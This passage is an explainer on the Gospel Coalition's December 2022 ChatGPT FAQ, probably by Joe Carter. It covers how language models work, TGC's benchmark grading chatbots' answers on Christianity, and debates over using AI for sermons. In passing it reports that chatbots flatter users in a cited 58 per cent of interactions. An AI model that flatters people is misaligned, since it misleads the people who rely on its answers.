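# Joe Carter's Gospel Coalition explainers on ChatGPT and generative AI

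## Who is Joe Carter, and what has he written about AI for The Gospel Coalition?

Joe Carter is an American pastor and a senior writer for The Gospel Coalition (TGC), an evangelical Christian organisation that publishes articles, podcasts and conference talks for churches and lay readers. In early December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, TGC published a short question-and-answer article on what the program was and what it might mean for Christian ministry.

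Any account of Carter's writing on AI starts from that article, but its text doesn't name its writer. Carter's authorship is plausible but unconfirmed, and no later TGC article on AI has a confirmed Carter byline either. He may well have written more, but very little can be credited to him with confidence.

### Career

Besides writing for TGC, Carter is an associate pastor at McLean Bible Church in Arlington, Virginia. His Gospel Coalition author biography, *Joe Carter*, lists three practical books. He wrote *The Life and Faith Field Guide for Parents*, edited the *NIV Lifehacks Bible* and co-wrote *How to Argue Like Jesus*, a book on persuasion. Ligonier Ministries, a Protestant teaching organisation, lists the same two jobs in its one-line profile, *Joe Carter*, and gives his title as "Rev."

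An older biography at Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, describes Carter as a fifteen-year Marine Corps veteran who was then online editor of *First Things*, a magazine about religion and public life, and an adjunct professor of journalism at Patrick Henry College, a Christian college in Virginia. Earlier, he had been managing editor of the online magazine *Culture11* and of *The East Texas Tribune*. He had also handled communications for the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity and online communications for the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobbying group. He directed "Research and Rapid Response" for Mike Huckabee's presidential campaign; rapid response mostly means responding to news the same day.

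The job in those biographies closest to technology is the bioethics post, which was in communications. The biographies list no training in computing. Carter writes about AI as a journalist and a pastor. That is probably what TGC's readers want from him, but it is also a reason to check his technical claims against other sources.

Carter's way of explaining things is clearest in his posts for the Acton Institute, a think tank that makes a religious case for free markets. The posts on Acton Institute's *Joe Carter* mostly start from something in the news. One takes up a *New York Times* report that tariffs on imported washing machines had also raised the price of dryers, by $92 in a year. Another begins with a student at a CNN town hall who asked whether felons should vote from prison. He also wrote an occasional series on how American government works, which he pitched as "what you should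 have learned in school—but probably didn't", and a post that answers the question in its title, *When was the original Good Friday?* These posts aren't about AI, but TGC's explainers also start from a headline, or a question somebody might type into a search engine, and answer it for non-specialists.

### TGC and the FAQs format

In its donation appeals, The Gospel Coalition says it aims to "renew and unify the contemporary church in the ancient gospel". The gospel is the Christian message of salvation through Jesus Christ, and "gospel-centered ministry", a phrase that recurs throughout the ChatGPT article, is church work that keeps this message at its centre. The site's filters seem aimed more at people preparing sermons or Bible studies than at people looking for news. Visitors can sort an author's work by book of the Bible or by type, including sermons, courses, book reviews and conference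 talks.

The FAQs is TGC's format for explaining news events through short questions and answers, often opening with "What just happened?" The ChatGPT article has five questions. After the opening one, Carter asks what ChatGPT is and why it matters, why AI matters for pastors and churches, how much of the article an AI wrote, and what else the program can do. By his count, the first three answers total 541 words.

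An explainer is harder to write than it looks. It has to appear while people are still asking the question, or preferably before. Carter assumed that anyone who wasn't on Twitter had probably not heard of ChatGPT. Working that quickly leaves little time for reporting, so the piece quotes no engineer, theologian or outside critic, only the chatbot and a line adapted from Samuel Johnson. Every answer also has to make sense to a reader who is new to the subject, so Carter spells out abbreviations and keeps the technical detail to a sentence or two.

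The explainer also discusses what the event means for a church, whereas a secular explainer can stop once the reader understands the event. This religious application takes up the third answer and returns in the closing lines, where Carter suggests that AI may soon be an effective tool for ministry.

### Three terms

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. In training, it predicts the next word or piece of a word in a passage, then adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the right continuation more probable. After enough training, it can write whole paragraphs and answer questions, still one piece at a time. The article expands the "GPT" in ChatGPT as "generative pre-trained transformer". "Generative" means that the model generates text, and "pre-trained" means that it goes through general training before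 anyone adapts it to a particular job. A transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It lets the model take the earlier words of a passage into account when it picks the next one.

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. In a chat window, users can type requests to a large language model in ordinary language, read its replies and follow up without starting again. OpenAI has changed the underlying model many times since, so a description of ChatGPT from December 2022 describes its first version.

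ChatGPT belongs to the wider family of generative AI, systems that produce new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Denison Forum, a Christian ministry that comments on the news, gives nearly the same definition in *What is artificial intelligence?*, and the evangelical magazine Christianity Today describes ChatGPT as a chatbot that "generates brand original content when prompted". "Original" slightly overstates it, because the program composes its output on the spot but from patterns in its training material, and can produce a stock phrase as easily as a fresh one. A spam filter, by comparison, is AI that only sorts the messages people send it. One TGC article included two examples of generative AI output, one of them the picture at the top, which came from OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E.

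### The ChatGPT article: date, byline and numbers

The Gospel Coalition published *The FAQS: How an AI Chatbot May Affect Gospel-Centered Ministry* between about 5 and 9 December 2022. The article counts ChatGPT's users over its first five days, so the writer can't have finished much before 5 December. A post on the Christian discussion site Sharper Iron linked to the article under its full title on Friday 9 December (Filings, 2022). The article's first line dates ChatGPT's release to "earlier this week", which is slightly loose, since the release was on 30 November, the Wednesday of the week before.

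It is harder to establish who wrote the article. The writer jokes that colleagues find the writer's prose and manner robotic, so this is someone on TGC's staff or close to it. A later remark, that ChatGPT may need a few more years to replace Christian journalists, sounds like it comes from a journalist. These details fit Carter, a TGC writer who has taught journalism, but they could also fit some of his colleagues. Filings credited a quotation from the article to "TGC" and named no individual. Until a byline confirms the author, it is safest to attribute the article's opinions to an unnamed TGC writer.

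Even if the byline were confirmed, the named writer would have written less of the article than a byline usually implies. The writer says ChatGPT produced 455 of the first 541 words, everything except the "What just happened?" section, which leaves 86 words, or about one in six, written by a human. ChatGPT wrote the definition of ChatGPT, the case for its importance and the list of ministry uses. The writer described this text as functional but unstylish, and its ideas about ministry as "rather sophomoric." The writer's own views appear in the opening, the disclosure about the AI text, and the comments around the sample answers near the end.

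The opening also has the article's main statistic, a comparison of how long four services took to reach one million users:

| Service | Time to one million users |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5 days |
| Instagram | 2.5 months |
| Spotify | 5 months |
| Facebook | 10 months |

Christianity Today later printed the same figures for ChatGPT, Instagram and Facebook. The comparison is a reasonable measure of public curiosity, but the four launches were not much alike. Facebook began in 2004 as a site for Harvard students and spread from campus to campus. Instagram ran only on Apple devices at first. ChatGPT was free to try in a web browser and arrived when far more people were online. First-week user counts also can't show whether anybody came back.

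Users did come back to ChatGPT. Carter had guessed that within a few months it "could be a ubiquitous presence in your online life", and Christianity Today reported that the site had logged 100 million visitors by the end of January. *The ethics of ChatGPT*, Ladd's article for the British Christian charity CARE, gives an estimate of 800 million weekly users by autumn 2025 and more than a billion queries a day. Weekly use is much better evidence than a launch count, and it supports Carter's guess.

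### Other AI coverage at TGC

None of Carter's later AI articles for TGC has a confirmed byline. He may or may not have written an earlier one, *Did Google Create a Sentient AI or Just a Zombie?* Filings (2022) linked to it in a post of the same name on 28 July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, and again credited only "TGC". The article was about Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI unit who had come to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. In June, Lemoine published excerpts from a conversation with LaMDA. Google then fired him for violating its data security policies. The article opened with his claim that the company had discriminated against his religious beliefs.

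Christian readers discussed the topic under the link. One of them, Sharper Iron user Aaron Blumer, called the chatbot an algorithm "that makes words in response to other words" and denied that it was sentient in any sense. He still had some sympathy for Lemoine, because people instinctively take fluent language as a sign of a person. He thought the episode might push many to reconsider what makes someone a person.

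TGC's later credited material on AI is by Carter's colleagues. Mike Graham, programme director of TGC's Keller Center, asked seven AI platforms seven basic questions about the gospel, expecting similar answers. The answers differed, and only two platforms nudged the enquirer toward Christianity. Sarah Eekhoff Zylstra discusses the results with Graham and two other guests in *Can you trust AI?*, an episode of TGC's podcast *Recorded*. In an episode of TGC's podcast *Gospelbound*, host Collin Hansen calls AI "an apocalypse" in the word's old sense of a revelation, here about what it is to be human. That episode dates from 2025 or later, since its reading list includes Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

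TGC has also started a podcast on the subject, *Silicon Spiritualities*, hosted by Christopher Watkin. A TGC episode with Watkin runs for about an hour and covers AI companionship, consciousness, existential risk and transhumanism (the hope of using technology to outgrow human limits).

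## How does Carter explain ChatGPT, and how well has the explanation held up?

The writer of the ChatGPT FAQ, probably Carter, wrote the opening news item and then had ChatGPT generate a description of itself, so the FAQ contains very little human explanation of the chatbot.

### The FAQ's account of the technology

The opening answer calls ChatGPT the best AI chatbot in history and spells out "GPT", but explains nothing else about the technology. The second describes the program as a conversational language model from OpenAI, "a variant of the GPT-3 language model" adapted for chat. It says ChatGPT matters because language models had become much better at understanding and responding to people, which would allow better chatbots and virtual assistants. The third answer is about ministry.

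Most of this was right for 2022. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on a model from its GPT-3.5 series, an improved descendant of GPT-3, so "variant" is close enough. But the passage covers only ChatGPT's purpose, answering questions in conversation, and leaves out that it works by predicting text.

Carter waits until the fourth answer to disclose ChatGPT's part, apparently because he wanted readers to discover that they had been reading machine prose without noticing. He adds that it may soon be difficult or impossible to know whether we are dealing with a person or a bot online. This is a good demonstration of fluency but a much weaker one of accuracy, because a general description of a chatbot gives the program few chances to get a name, date or source wrong.

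The last answer is riskier. Carter says ChatGPT can already do the work of Google and Wikipedia in giving "relatively helpful answers", and he prints three samples: a summary of Paul's letter to the Ephesians, a comparison of Arminianism with Calvinism (two Protestant accounts of how God's choice relates to human choice), and an explanation of the gospel. He assesses only the third individually, calling it "clear, succinct, biblical, and enthusiastic."

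Carter should also have commented on the second sample, in which ChatGPT wrote that the Dutch theologian Jacobus Arminius "rejected the teachings of John Calvin". Arminius was a Reformed minister who disputed predestination but agreed with Calvin about much else. The sample also omits the classical Arminian belief that people can turn to God only because grace first enables them, so Arminianism sounds like a doctrine of unaided free will. These faults are fairly small, but they are easy to miss in a fluent summary.

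### From predicting text to a false citation

The explanation missing from the FAQ isn't very long. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

At each training step, the model gets a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training lowers the total penalty. When the model writes, it picks each token according to the probabilities it assigns. This process doesn't reward truth directly, but true statements get higher probabilities when the training text repeats them often.

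A model fresh from this stage continues text, which isn't the same as answering a question. It might follow one question with five more. Companies therefore tune it on human feedback. Graham, in *AI Christian Benchmark*, a TGC report of September 2025, lays out the stages that OpenAI published for GPT-4:

1. Human trainers write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on them.
2. Trainers rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, from best to worst.
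3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings.
4. The chatbot generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

This tuning can reduce errors, since trainers mark down the falsehoods they notice. But it can also encourage errors, because people tend to like complete, confident answers, and a trainer who doesn't look up a footnote may reward a convincing fake one.

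This example is not from the FAQ, and its probabilities are made up. Suppose someone asks a chatbot without web search to explain Ephesians 2:8 and support the explanation with a quotation from a commentary. Once the chatbot has written "For by grace you have been saved through", the next word, "faith", might have a probability of 99 per cent, because the verse appears many thousands of times in the training text. The chatbot then produces a decent paragraph on grace for much the same reason.

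A scholarly quotation is harder for the model to get right. Sermons and essays often give a scholar's name, a title, a sentence in quotation marks and a page number, so the model can easily reproduce that pattern. But the sentence and its page number may appear only once in the training text, or never. Page 97 might get a probability of 3 per cent, page 112 another 3 per cent, and so on through the book, and the program still picks one. The reader gets a correct Bible verse and a hallucinated quotation in the same confident prose, with no sign that the verse was nearly certain and the quotation was a guess.

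Other Christian publications gave similar explanations. In Christianity Today's *Christians Are Asking ChatGPT About God. Is This Different From Googling?* (2023), Pablo Ruz Salmones, who runs a technology company in Mexico City, argued that language models make things up because they contain no source of truth. Working Preacher's *Preaching and AI* also attributes hallucination to how models choose probable words, and notes that under ChatGPT's terms of use, people are supposed to check its output.

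Graham's shorter account in The Gospel Coalition's *Can You Rely on AI for Theology?* says that the model puts together the words most likely to occur next to each other. That is a fair description of the first stage of training, but it fits a tuned chatbot less well because tuning changes which words are likely. Graham's claim that "reasoning is largely not taking place" has held up poorly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes rapid gains in reasoning, coding and mathematics during 2025. DeepSeek R1, the top scorer in Graham's test, comes from a line of models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to work through a problem before answering.

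### The limits named in the FAQ

The FAQ names few limits beyond Carter's remarks about style, sophomoric ideas and journalism. ChatGPT itself contributed one, that AI can't supply the human element of ministry. The FAQ asserts these limits with little explanation, except for "sophomoric". Carter uses that word to mean what an average college sophomore would put in an essay, and readers can check this against the text above it.

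The article doesn't mention that ChatGPT can make false statements or invent sources. The omission is partly excusable because Carter wrote the piece so quickly. Still, OpenAI's launch announcement had warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but incorrect answers, and Carter could have included that warning in one sentence. Without a confirmed later article by Carter, his view of hallucination is unknown.

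The warning mattered because of the comparison with Google and Wikipedia. Google gives users links and Wikipedia gives them footnotes, but in December 2022 ChatGPT couldn't search the web, and its users had only the answer. The comparison correctly predicted what people would use chatbots for, but it overstated how well they could check the results.

It is fairer now, because many chatbots search the web and link to what they find. Graham reproduces figures from the consultancy Profound on the sites that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews cited between August 2024 and June 2025. A link to a real page removes some of the danger in the Ephesians example, since the reader can open it and look for the quotation, but the source may still be a poor one. When Graham's team asked xAI's Grok 4 why God allows suffering, one answer cited a post by an X user called "PooopPeee2".

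### TGC's test of seven chatbots

The report by Graham, Carter's colleague, is TGC's closest thing to a check on the FAQ's optimism. Graham worried about the move from search engines to chatbots. Someone who googles a religious question still has to choose among links, whereas a chatbot gives one answer and the user can't see how it weighed the alternatives.

The seven questions were among the most googled about Christianity, and the team put them to the free versions of the seven platforms without adding context. Seven Christian scholars edited the marking rubrics and graded the answers by hand out of 100. They included Peter Williams, who leads the Bible research institute Tyndale House in Cambridge, and New Testament professor Michael Kruger. A score of 65 or more broadly meant agreement with the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share. A score of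 80 or more meant agreement with TGC's own foundation documents and historic Protestant confessions.

| Model | Overall | Who is Jesus? | What is the gospel? | Does God exist? | Why suffering? | Did Jesus rise? | Was Jesus real? | Is the Bible reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 64 | 53 | 76 | 63 | 63 | 70 | 74 | 55 |
| Perplexity | 64 | 61 | 63 | 65 | 69 | 61 | 67 | 64 |
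| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 63 | 81 | 55 | 68 | 52 | 49 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 63 | 70 | 51 | 64 | 55 | 48 | 65 |
| Grok 4 | 52 | 43 | 56 | 61 | 47 | 61 | 52 | 44 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | 51 | 67 | 54 | 48 | 43 | 48 | 44 |
| Llama 3.7 | 40 | 43 | 52 | 26 | 41 | 36 | 33 | 48 |

No model reached 65 overall. Eleven of the 49 scores on individual questions were 65 or higher, and only Gemini's answer on the gospel scored above 80. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 70 on that question, above the Nicene mark but well below TGC's. In 2022, Carter was delighted with ChatGPT's answer to nearly the same question. The model and the wording were different, so the score doesn't show a decline, but TGC's later graders were probably harder to please than Carter.

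DeepSeek's lead is much smaller than The Gospel Coalition's publicity suggests. In the group's article, Graham calls DeepSeek the number one platform "by far". DeepSeek averages 64.9 across the published question scores, and Perplexity, an answer engine that combines web search with several models, averages 64.3. Each came first on two questions. Graham also says that DeepSeek beat the Silicon Valley models on nearly everything except God's existence, and suspects Chinese censorship on that question. But DeepSeek came second on it, behind Perplexity, and did worse on who Jesus is and on the Bible's reliability.

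The grouping of the models is also slightly inconsistent. In Graham's report, DeepSeek and Perplexity guide readers toward Christianity, Gemini and GPT-4o give "all sides" answers, and Grok, Claude and Llama guide readers away. The TGC article places Claude among the "all sides" models. The slides in G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026) likewise show three pluralist models and two that nudge people away.

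### What the scores measure

The scores reflect at least factual accuracy and willingness to answer from within Christianity. When asked whether Jesus was a real person, Meta's Llama usually began by calling his existence a matter of ongoing scholarly debate. Its score of 33 seems deserved, because historians generally agree that he existed, so the answer is misleading by secular standards too. When asked about the resurrection, Llama answered that there was limited empirical evidence either way and that belief depended largely on faith. It scored 36, though many secular historians would find that answer fair. DeepSeek scored 70, though its answers included a claim that a different panel might have marked down, that many scholars consider the resurrection "highly probable".

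Graham is open about the standard, and there is nothing wrong with an evangelical organisation grading by evangelical criteria. But a low score is not an error rate. The seven graders work in different fields but share roughly the same theology, so we can't infer from their agreement how a Catholic, a Muslim or an atheist would have graded the same answers.

Graham lists the small number of questions and the limits of hand grading among the test's main weaknesses. The choice of models is another. The test aimed to copy what ordinary people do, but his "DeepSeek R1" was an 8-billion-parameter model that combined R1's training with Alibaba's Qwen3, far smaller than the full R1 behind DeepSeek's own chatbot. It is also unclear what "Llama 3.7" was, since Meta's numbered releases went from 3.3 to 4.

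Graham's explanation for the differences is shakier than the scores. He reasons that the models share nearly the same technology and training data, so the gaps must come from alignment, the tuning and rules companies use to steer a model's behaviour. As evidence, he cites opening sentences that recur almost word for word, which he considers mathematically improbable without human interference. But next-word prediction could explain the repetition more simply, because a model that gives a stock opening a very high probability will produce it again and again without anyone inserting it.

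Alignment probably matters. The G20 Interfaith Forum slides list human involvement in 32 of 36 types of alignment procedure. This shows that people shape the models, but not that anyone shaped the answers about Jesus. Graham's flow charts also describe GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V2, which are older than the models he tested. Differences in size, training data, search and answer length could explain part of the gap. Llama's answers, for instance, were about a third as long as the others.

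### Later tests

In a second test soon afterward, Gloo, a Colorado company led by the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, asked models 807 questions and scored the answers on "biblical grounding, theological coherence and moral clarity". The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek R1 both made the top six, according to The Star's *China’s Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models in Christian values* (2025). The results had changed by the following June. In Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), which compares 36 models, scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 family fell the least when Gloo applied its Christian criteria, while scores for Anthropic's models all fell significantly.

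Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities tested 27 models against a standard that isn't tied to one faith. They used 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and addiction, and collected 11,250 ratings from 1,125 American adults on whether people expected religion to come up in the answers. The researchers want a model to recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. A chatbot could meet that standard and still score poorly with Graham's graders, who were marking its theology.

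*Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), the French version of a later edition of TGC's own test, covers 46 models and adds scores for ethics, emotional attachment and Bible knowledge. The most surprising result in 2025 was that Chinese models beat Silicon Valley's on theology, but in the 2026 edition they no longer do.

In the new ethics test, the average score was 2.3 out of 5 when the question didn't mention Christianity and 3.9 when it did. This supports Graham's 2025 view that questions without added context tested what models say by default more than what they are able to say. He also wrote that every platform could get full marks on the seven theology questions if the user asked for answers in line with the Nicene Creed. The 3.9 average suggests that context isn't always enough to get full marks, at least in ethics.

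Graham and Noble also find that AI now outscores humans on multiple-choice questions about the Bible. This is good evidence that chatbots have become strong on basic biblical facts, and it makes the FAQ's "relatively helpful" seem modest. It is weaker evidence about whether they invent sources, because a multiple-choice question includes the right answer, while a pastor who asks for a commentary quotation relies on the model to supply the words, the author and the page.

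## What does Carter say Christians may use AI for, and what does he warn against?

Carter probably wrote The Gospel Coalition's ChatGPT FAQ, published in December 2022. His own recommendation is a tentative sentence at the end, where he says that if ChatGPT can give answers like its explanation of the gospel, it may soon become an effective tool for ministry. ChatGPT produced nearly all the FAQ's practical suggestions and its main warning. Carter chose to print them but called the ideas sophomoric, so he was hardly urging churches to adopt them. He may have said more about AI elsewhere.

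### Suggested uses

| Use | Who suggested it | Limit stated in the FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring online evangelism to people's interests and analysing the results | ChatGPT | None |
| Managing volunteers, events and communications | ChatGPT | None |
| Finding trends in religious texts and helping to prepare sermons | ChatGPT | None |
| Personal advice and counselling for churchgoers | ChatGPT | Only people can give spiritual guidance |
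| Answering questions about the Bible and doctrine | Carter | Answers are "relatively helpful" |
| Explaining the gospel | Carter | Answers must be as good as his sample |

Some of this is office work, such as drawing up a volunteer rota, and is unlikely to raise theological concerns, but counselling does. ChatGPT proposed "personalized advice and counseling" and, one paragraph later, wrote that only people can truly provide personal connection and spiritual guidance. The two statements are compatible if the AI sticks to practical matters such as household budgets. But someone who asks for help with a failing marriage probably needs both practical and spiritual help, and the FAQ has no rule for that case. Carter printed both statements without comment, but he should have questioned the first.

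Carter's colleagues have since been firmer. Guests on *Silicon Spiritualities*, The Gospel Coalition's podcast, argue that Christians should never outsource to machines what God made them to need other people for. Many teenagers already do something close to that, according to a Common Sense Media survey that The Gospel Coalition cites. It found that 72 per cent of teenagers had used AI as a companion, and a third said they would rather discuss serious matters with AI than with people.

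ChatGPT's list also heavily emphasizes efficiency. A writer for The Gospel Coalition describes Christian "pragmatists" who ask only whether a tool will save time, save money or reach more people, which are roughly the benefits ChatGPT listed. The writer thinks these are fair questions for anyone running a church, but that usefulness alone doesn't justify using a tool. This is surely right, since a church might also reach more people by lying to them. Still, the principle doesn't rule out any particular use of AI until somebody names a duty that use would break.

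Carter's three examples are all questions about the Bible or doctrine, and he gives no instructions with them. But it matters who is asking, because a pastor can probably spot a bad summary of Ephesians, while someone who needs the gospel explained is least able to tell whether the explanation is right.

Two of Carter's colleagues have supplied some of the conditions missing from his advice. Mike Graham, who ran The Gospel Coalition's chatbot test, told the organization that people should go to the Bible or to books first when they can. If they do ask a chatbot, he said, they should add context, for instance that they are a Presbyterian pastor and want an answer consistent with the Westminster Confession. That makes the answer more useful to the pastor, but someone new to Christianity has no confession to name.

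The other colleague, who works in AI and writes for The Gospel Coalition, reads a passage such as John 1, meditates on it and only then types "Explain John 1". The reply is a generic but well-informed summary, which the colleague estimates saves five to ten minutes in an hour of study. One advantage over a printed commentary is being able to push back and ask follow-up questions. The colleague relies on prior theological training to judge the answers and still uses commentaries when preparing to teach.

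Carter gives no advice on writing with AI, but he demonstrates it by having ChatGPT write most of the opening answers. In *Wise and Helpful Ways for Christians To Experiment With AI*, the Christian blogger Tim Challies sets a stricter rule for himself. He is comfortable with AI as "an assistant, but not a substitute" and won't use it deceptively or let it take over his creative work. For example, he has it summarise long videos so that he can decide whether to watch them. Carter's experiment meets Challies's standard on deception, since he disclosed ChatGPT's role within the article, but he plainly used ChatGPT as a substitute.

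A reply to Challies in Mere Orthodoxy, an online Christian magazine, describes his advice as good but says he could have said more. It also repeats an estimate that chatbots flatter their users in 58 per cent of interactions. For the AI worker at The Gospel Coalition, the remedy is to dictate rough ideas, use the transcript as raw material and ignore any praise that comes with it.

### Carter's cautions

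In the FAQ, Carter himself warns about the quality of ChatGPT's writing and the difficulty of telling humans from bots online. A third caution, that AI can never replace the human element of ministry, comes from text ChatGPT generated. One way to test a caution is to ask whether it would still apply if the technology worked perfectly.

The complaint about quality no longer holds, because chatbots write far better now than they did in 2022. Carter borrows Samuel Johnson's joke comparing a woman preaching to a dog walking on its hind legs, which is done badly but surprises people because it is done at all. The comparison doesn't fit a chatbot that writes well. A pastor who avoided AI sermons only because they read like a sophomore's essay would have little reason to avoid them today.

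Carter's warning about bots gets stronger as the technology improves. His hidden ChatGPT text is decent evidence for it, at least for readers who didn't notice. But he only makes a prediction and never explains why a Christian should mind. The obvious reason is honesty. If a church lets someone confide in a "volunteer" who is really a chatbot, it has deceived that person even if every reply is kind and accurate. Carter's prediction that telling bots from people will be "difficult—if not impossible" fits messages from strangers, but it is probably too strong in general, because a church can label its bots and a member can call the pastor.

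ChatGPT's line about the human element is harder to assess because it comes with no argument. The part about personal connection is true almost by definition, since that needs two persons. The part about spiritual guidance is less clear, because Christians regularly take guidance from books, often by authors who died centuries ago. The claim needs an explanation of why a page of Augustine can guide a reader and a page from ChatGPT can't, and Carter doesn't offer one.

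### Preaching

Russell Moore, then the editor of Christianity Today, did try to answer in *AI Might Teach, But It Can't Preach* (2023), and his answer is mostly in the title. He returned to the subject in Christianity Today (2024) with the example of a gospel tract found in the street. The finder may have no idea who wrote it but knows that a human being did, and the same is true of someone reading Augustine.

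Moore is "almost persuaded" that AI belongs in the same category as the quill Paul used for his letters, since human beings design the programs and God's word has power in any format. He also accepts that people may be uneasy because the technology is new. His tract example doesn't settle the case of a pastor who prompts ChatGPT, reads the result carefully and agrees with every line. That sermon also has a human being behind it, although ChatGPT, unlike a pen, suggests what to write.

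Jason Thacker, a Southern Baptist ethicist, draws nearly the same line in an interview carried by Biblical Recorder, a Baptist news outlet. ChatGPT "may be presenting the Gospel, but it is not preaching the Gospel", he says, because the gospel changes people and doesn't merely inform them. He explains this partly by saying that AI is a created thing, but that alone can't explain the difference, because in Christian teaching preachers are created too. He also says AI lacks the spiritual capacities of a believer, which would remain true however good the software became.

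Carter may not disagree with either man. A "tool for gospel-centered ministry" could present the gospel while people do the preaching, but he doesn't discuss whether presenting the gospel differs from preaching it.

Many ministers are open to some help from AI. Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025) cites a 2024 Barna Group survey in which 12 per cent of senior Protestant clergy were comfortable using AI to write sermons and 43 per cent saw merit in it for preparation and research. Naomi Sease Carriker, a Lutheran pastor in North Carolina, compares the weekly sermon to "a mini research paper", which helps explain the higher figure for research.

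The most practical treatment of the problem comes from Eric Beach (2025), in *The Pastor's Public Ministry and Generative AI*, an article for the church ministry 9Marks. Beach has been a lay elder, has a doctorate on the Puritan William Perkins and spent a decade in engineering jobs at large technology companies. He thinks pastors have some Christian liberty here, meaning that some may avoid AI and others may use it with care. He discusses only preaching and public prayer, where he sees five pitfalls:

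1. **Plagiarism.** A pastor who presents AI text as his own is plagiarising, and AI makes this easier than ever.
2. **Lost reflection.** A pastor who asks a chatbot for an outline before wrestling with the passage will understand it less well.
3. **Lost application.** ChatGPT doesn't know the couple in the congregation who are struggling with infertility.
4. **Lost discipling.** The main preacher at Beach's church spends 90 minutes every Wednesday working on the sermon with any members who want to come.
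5. **Inaccuracy.** AI fabricates things, and pastors who use it for speed are the ones least likely to check.

Inaccuracy, which Carter leaves out of the FAQ, is the only problem that would disappear completely if the technology worked perfectly. Beach advises checking everything, and he sensibly warns pastors who promise to do so that the hurry that led them to use AI will also tempt them to skip the checking.

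A pastor who described his congregation to a chatbot might well get apt suggestions for applying a sermon, but he would be handing over people's private troubles. Beach's better point is that members listen differently to someone who knows them. When he preached on Psalm 16, he spent an hour going through the membership directory and thinking about how the psalm applied to each person's life. Even a perfect list of applications from ChatGPT wouldn't have given him that time thinking about each member.

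The argument about reflection is strong but narrower than it first appears. Beach compares the pastor to a child who has to work through multiplication before using a calculator. The child eventually gets the calculator, so the comparison supports asking pastors to reflect before they use AI, not banning it. Beach seems to accept this, and he would also discourage pastors from starting with a commentary, though less strongly. The discipling argument has a similar limit, since a pastor who saves three hours with AI could, but might not, spend them with his members.

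The Gospel Coalition Africa's writer is firmer about finished text, telling pastors never to preach a complete AI manuscript. The writer is open to pastors asking AI for an outline or for ways to approach a passage, so long as this doesn't take the place of prayerful struggle with the text. Beach would want pastors to struggle with the text before they ask for an outline.

Beach and the AI worker at The Gospel Coalition appear to disagree about plagiarism, mostly because they are answering different questions. The AI worker asked a chatbot for a sermon on John 1:1–3 in the style of the late New York pastor Tim Keller, and argues that the result was imitation, not theft, because the model generates new sentences from patterns in Keller's work. (Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so the sentences aren't guaranteed to be new.) Beach objects to a pastor letting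 his congregation believe he wrote something he didn't, which is a problem even if the AI's text is wholly original.

Disclosure would solve this problem, and Carter did disclose ChatGPT's share of the FAQ, but he didn't make this a rule for others. It would be an odd rule for sermons. A pastor who announced that ChatGPT had written five-sixths of his sermon would be honest, but the congregation might reasonably question how much work he had done that week.

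The same AI worker also came closest to running an experiment on sermon preparation. After the shallow Keller imitation, the writer asked the chatbot an ordered series of questions, first about the passage's author and historical setting, then about its grammar and place in the Bible's larger story, and finally about its theology and application. The output was far more nuanced and persuasive, but it seemed hollow compared with what the writer produced by following the same steps by hand.

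This is weak evidence about quality, because one person compared the machine's work with his or her own, knowing which was which. A blind comparison by church members would be much more convincing. The writer also expected the gap in academic quality to narrow quickly, perhaps before the end of 2025. But the writer's main argument doesn't depend on that gap. It is that teaching the Bible is first a spiritual discipline, in which the teacher wrestles with God through the text, and only secondarily academic work. If preparation is partly meant to change the preacher, ChatGPT can't replace it, however much it improves.

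Christianity Today's *ChatGPT Has No Future in the Pulpit* (2023) has much the same emphasis as Carter's explainers. In it, a preacher named Alison describes asking ChatGPT for a sermon on the parable of the lost sheep. The text arrived without days of anguish, without the inspiration she usually begs God for and, as she puts it, without her. She and her co-writer were more generous than Carter about ChatGPT's work. They had found its sermons "biblical, organized, and clear", so their objection can't be poor quality.

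These arguments show that a preacher loses something by skipping the work, but they don't quite show that the congregation does. Paul told the Philippians he was glad that Christ was preached, even by people with bad motives, and in the sixteenth century the Church of England issued books of homilies for its clergy to read aloud. The Gospel Coalition writer who criticises pragmatists calls writing sermons the "scriptural duty of pastors". The Bible certainly tells pastors to preach and teach, but the claim that they must write every sermon themselves needs a further argument. The writer's other reason, that a machine can't know a congregation or respond to the Holy Spirit, comes closer to providing one.

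Much of this reflects a worry about dependence, which Carter doesn't raise in the FAQ. Keith Plummer, a divinity school dean, told The Gospel Coalition that people often mature through friction, such as the difficulty of working out how to express an idea. That can't mean all friction is good. Gospel Coalition podcast guests usefully distinguish toil from truly human labour. Drawing up a rota is mostly toil. Sermon preparation involves both, which may be why it causes so much argument.

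### Prayer

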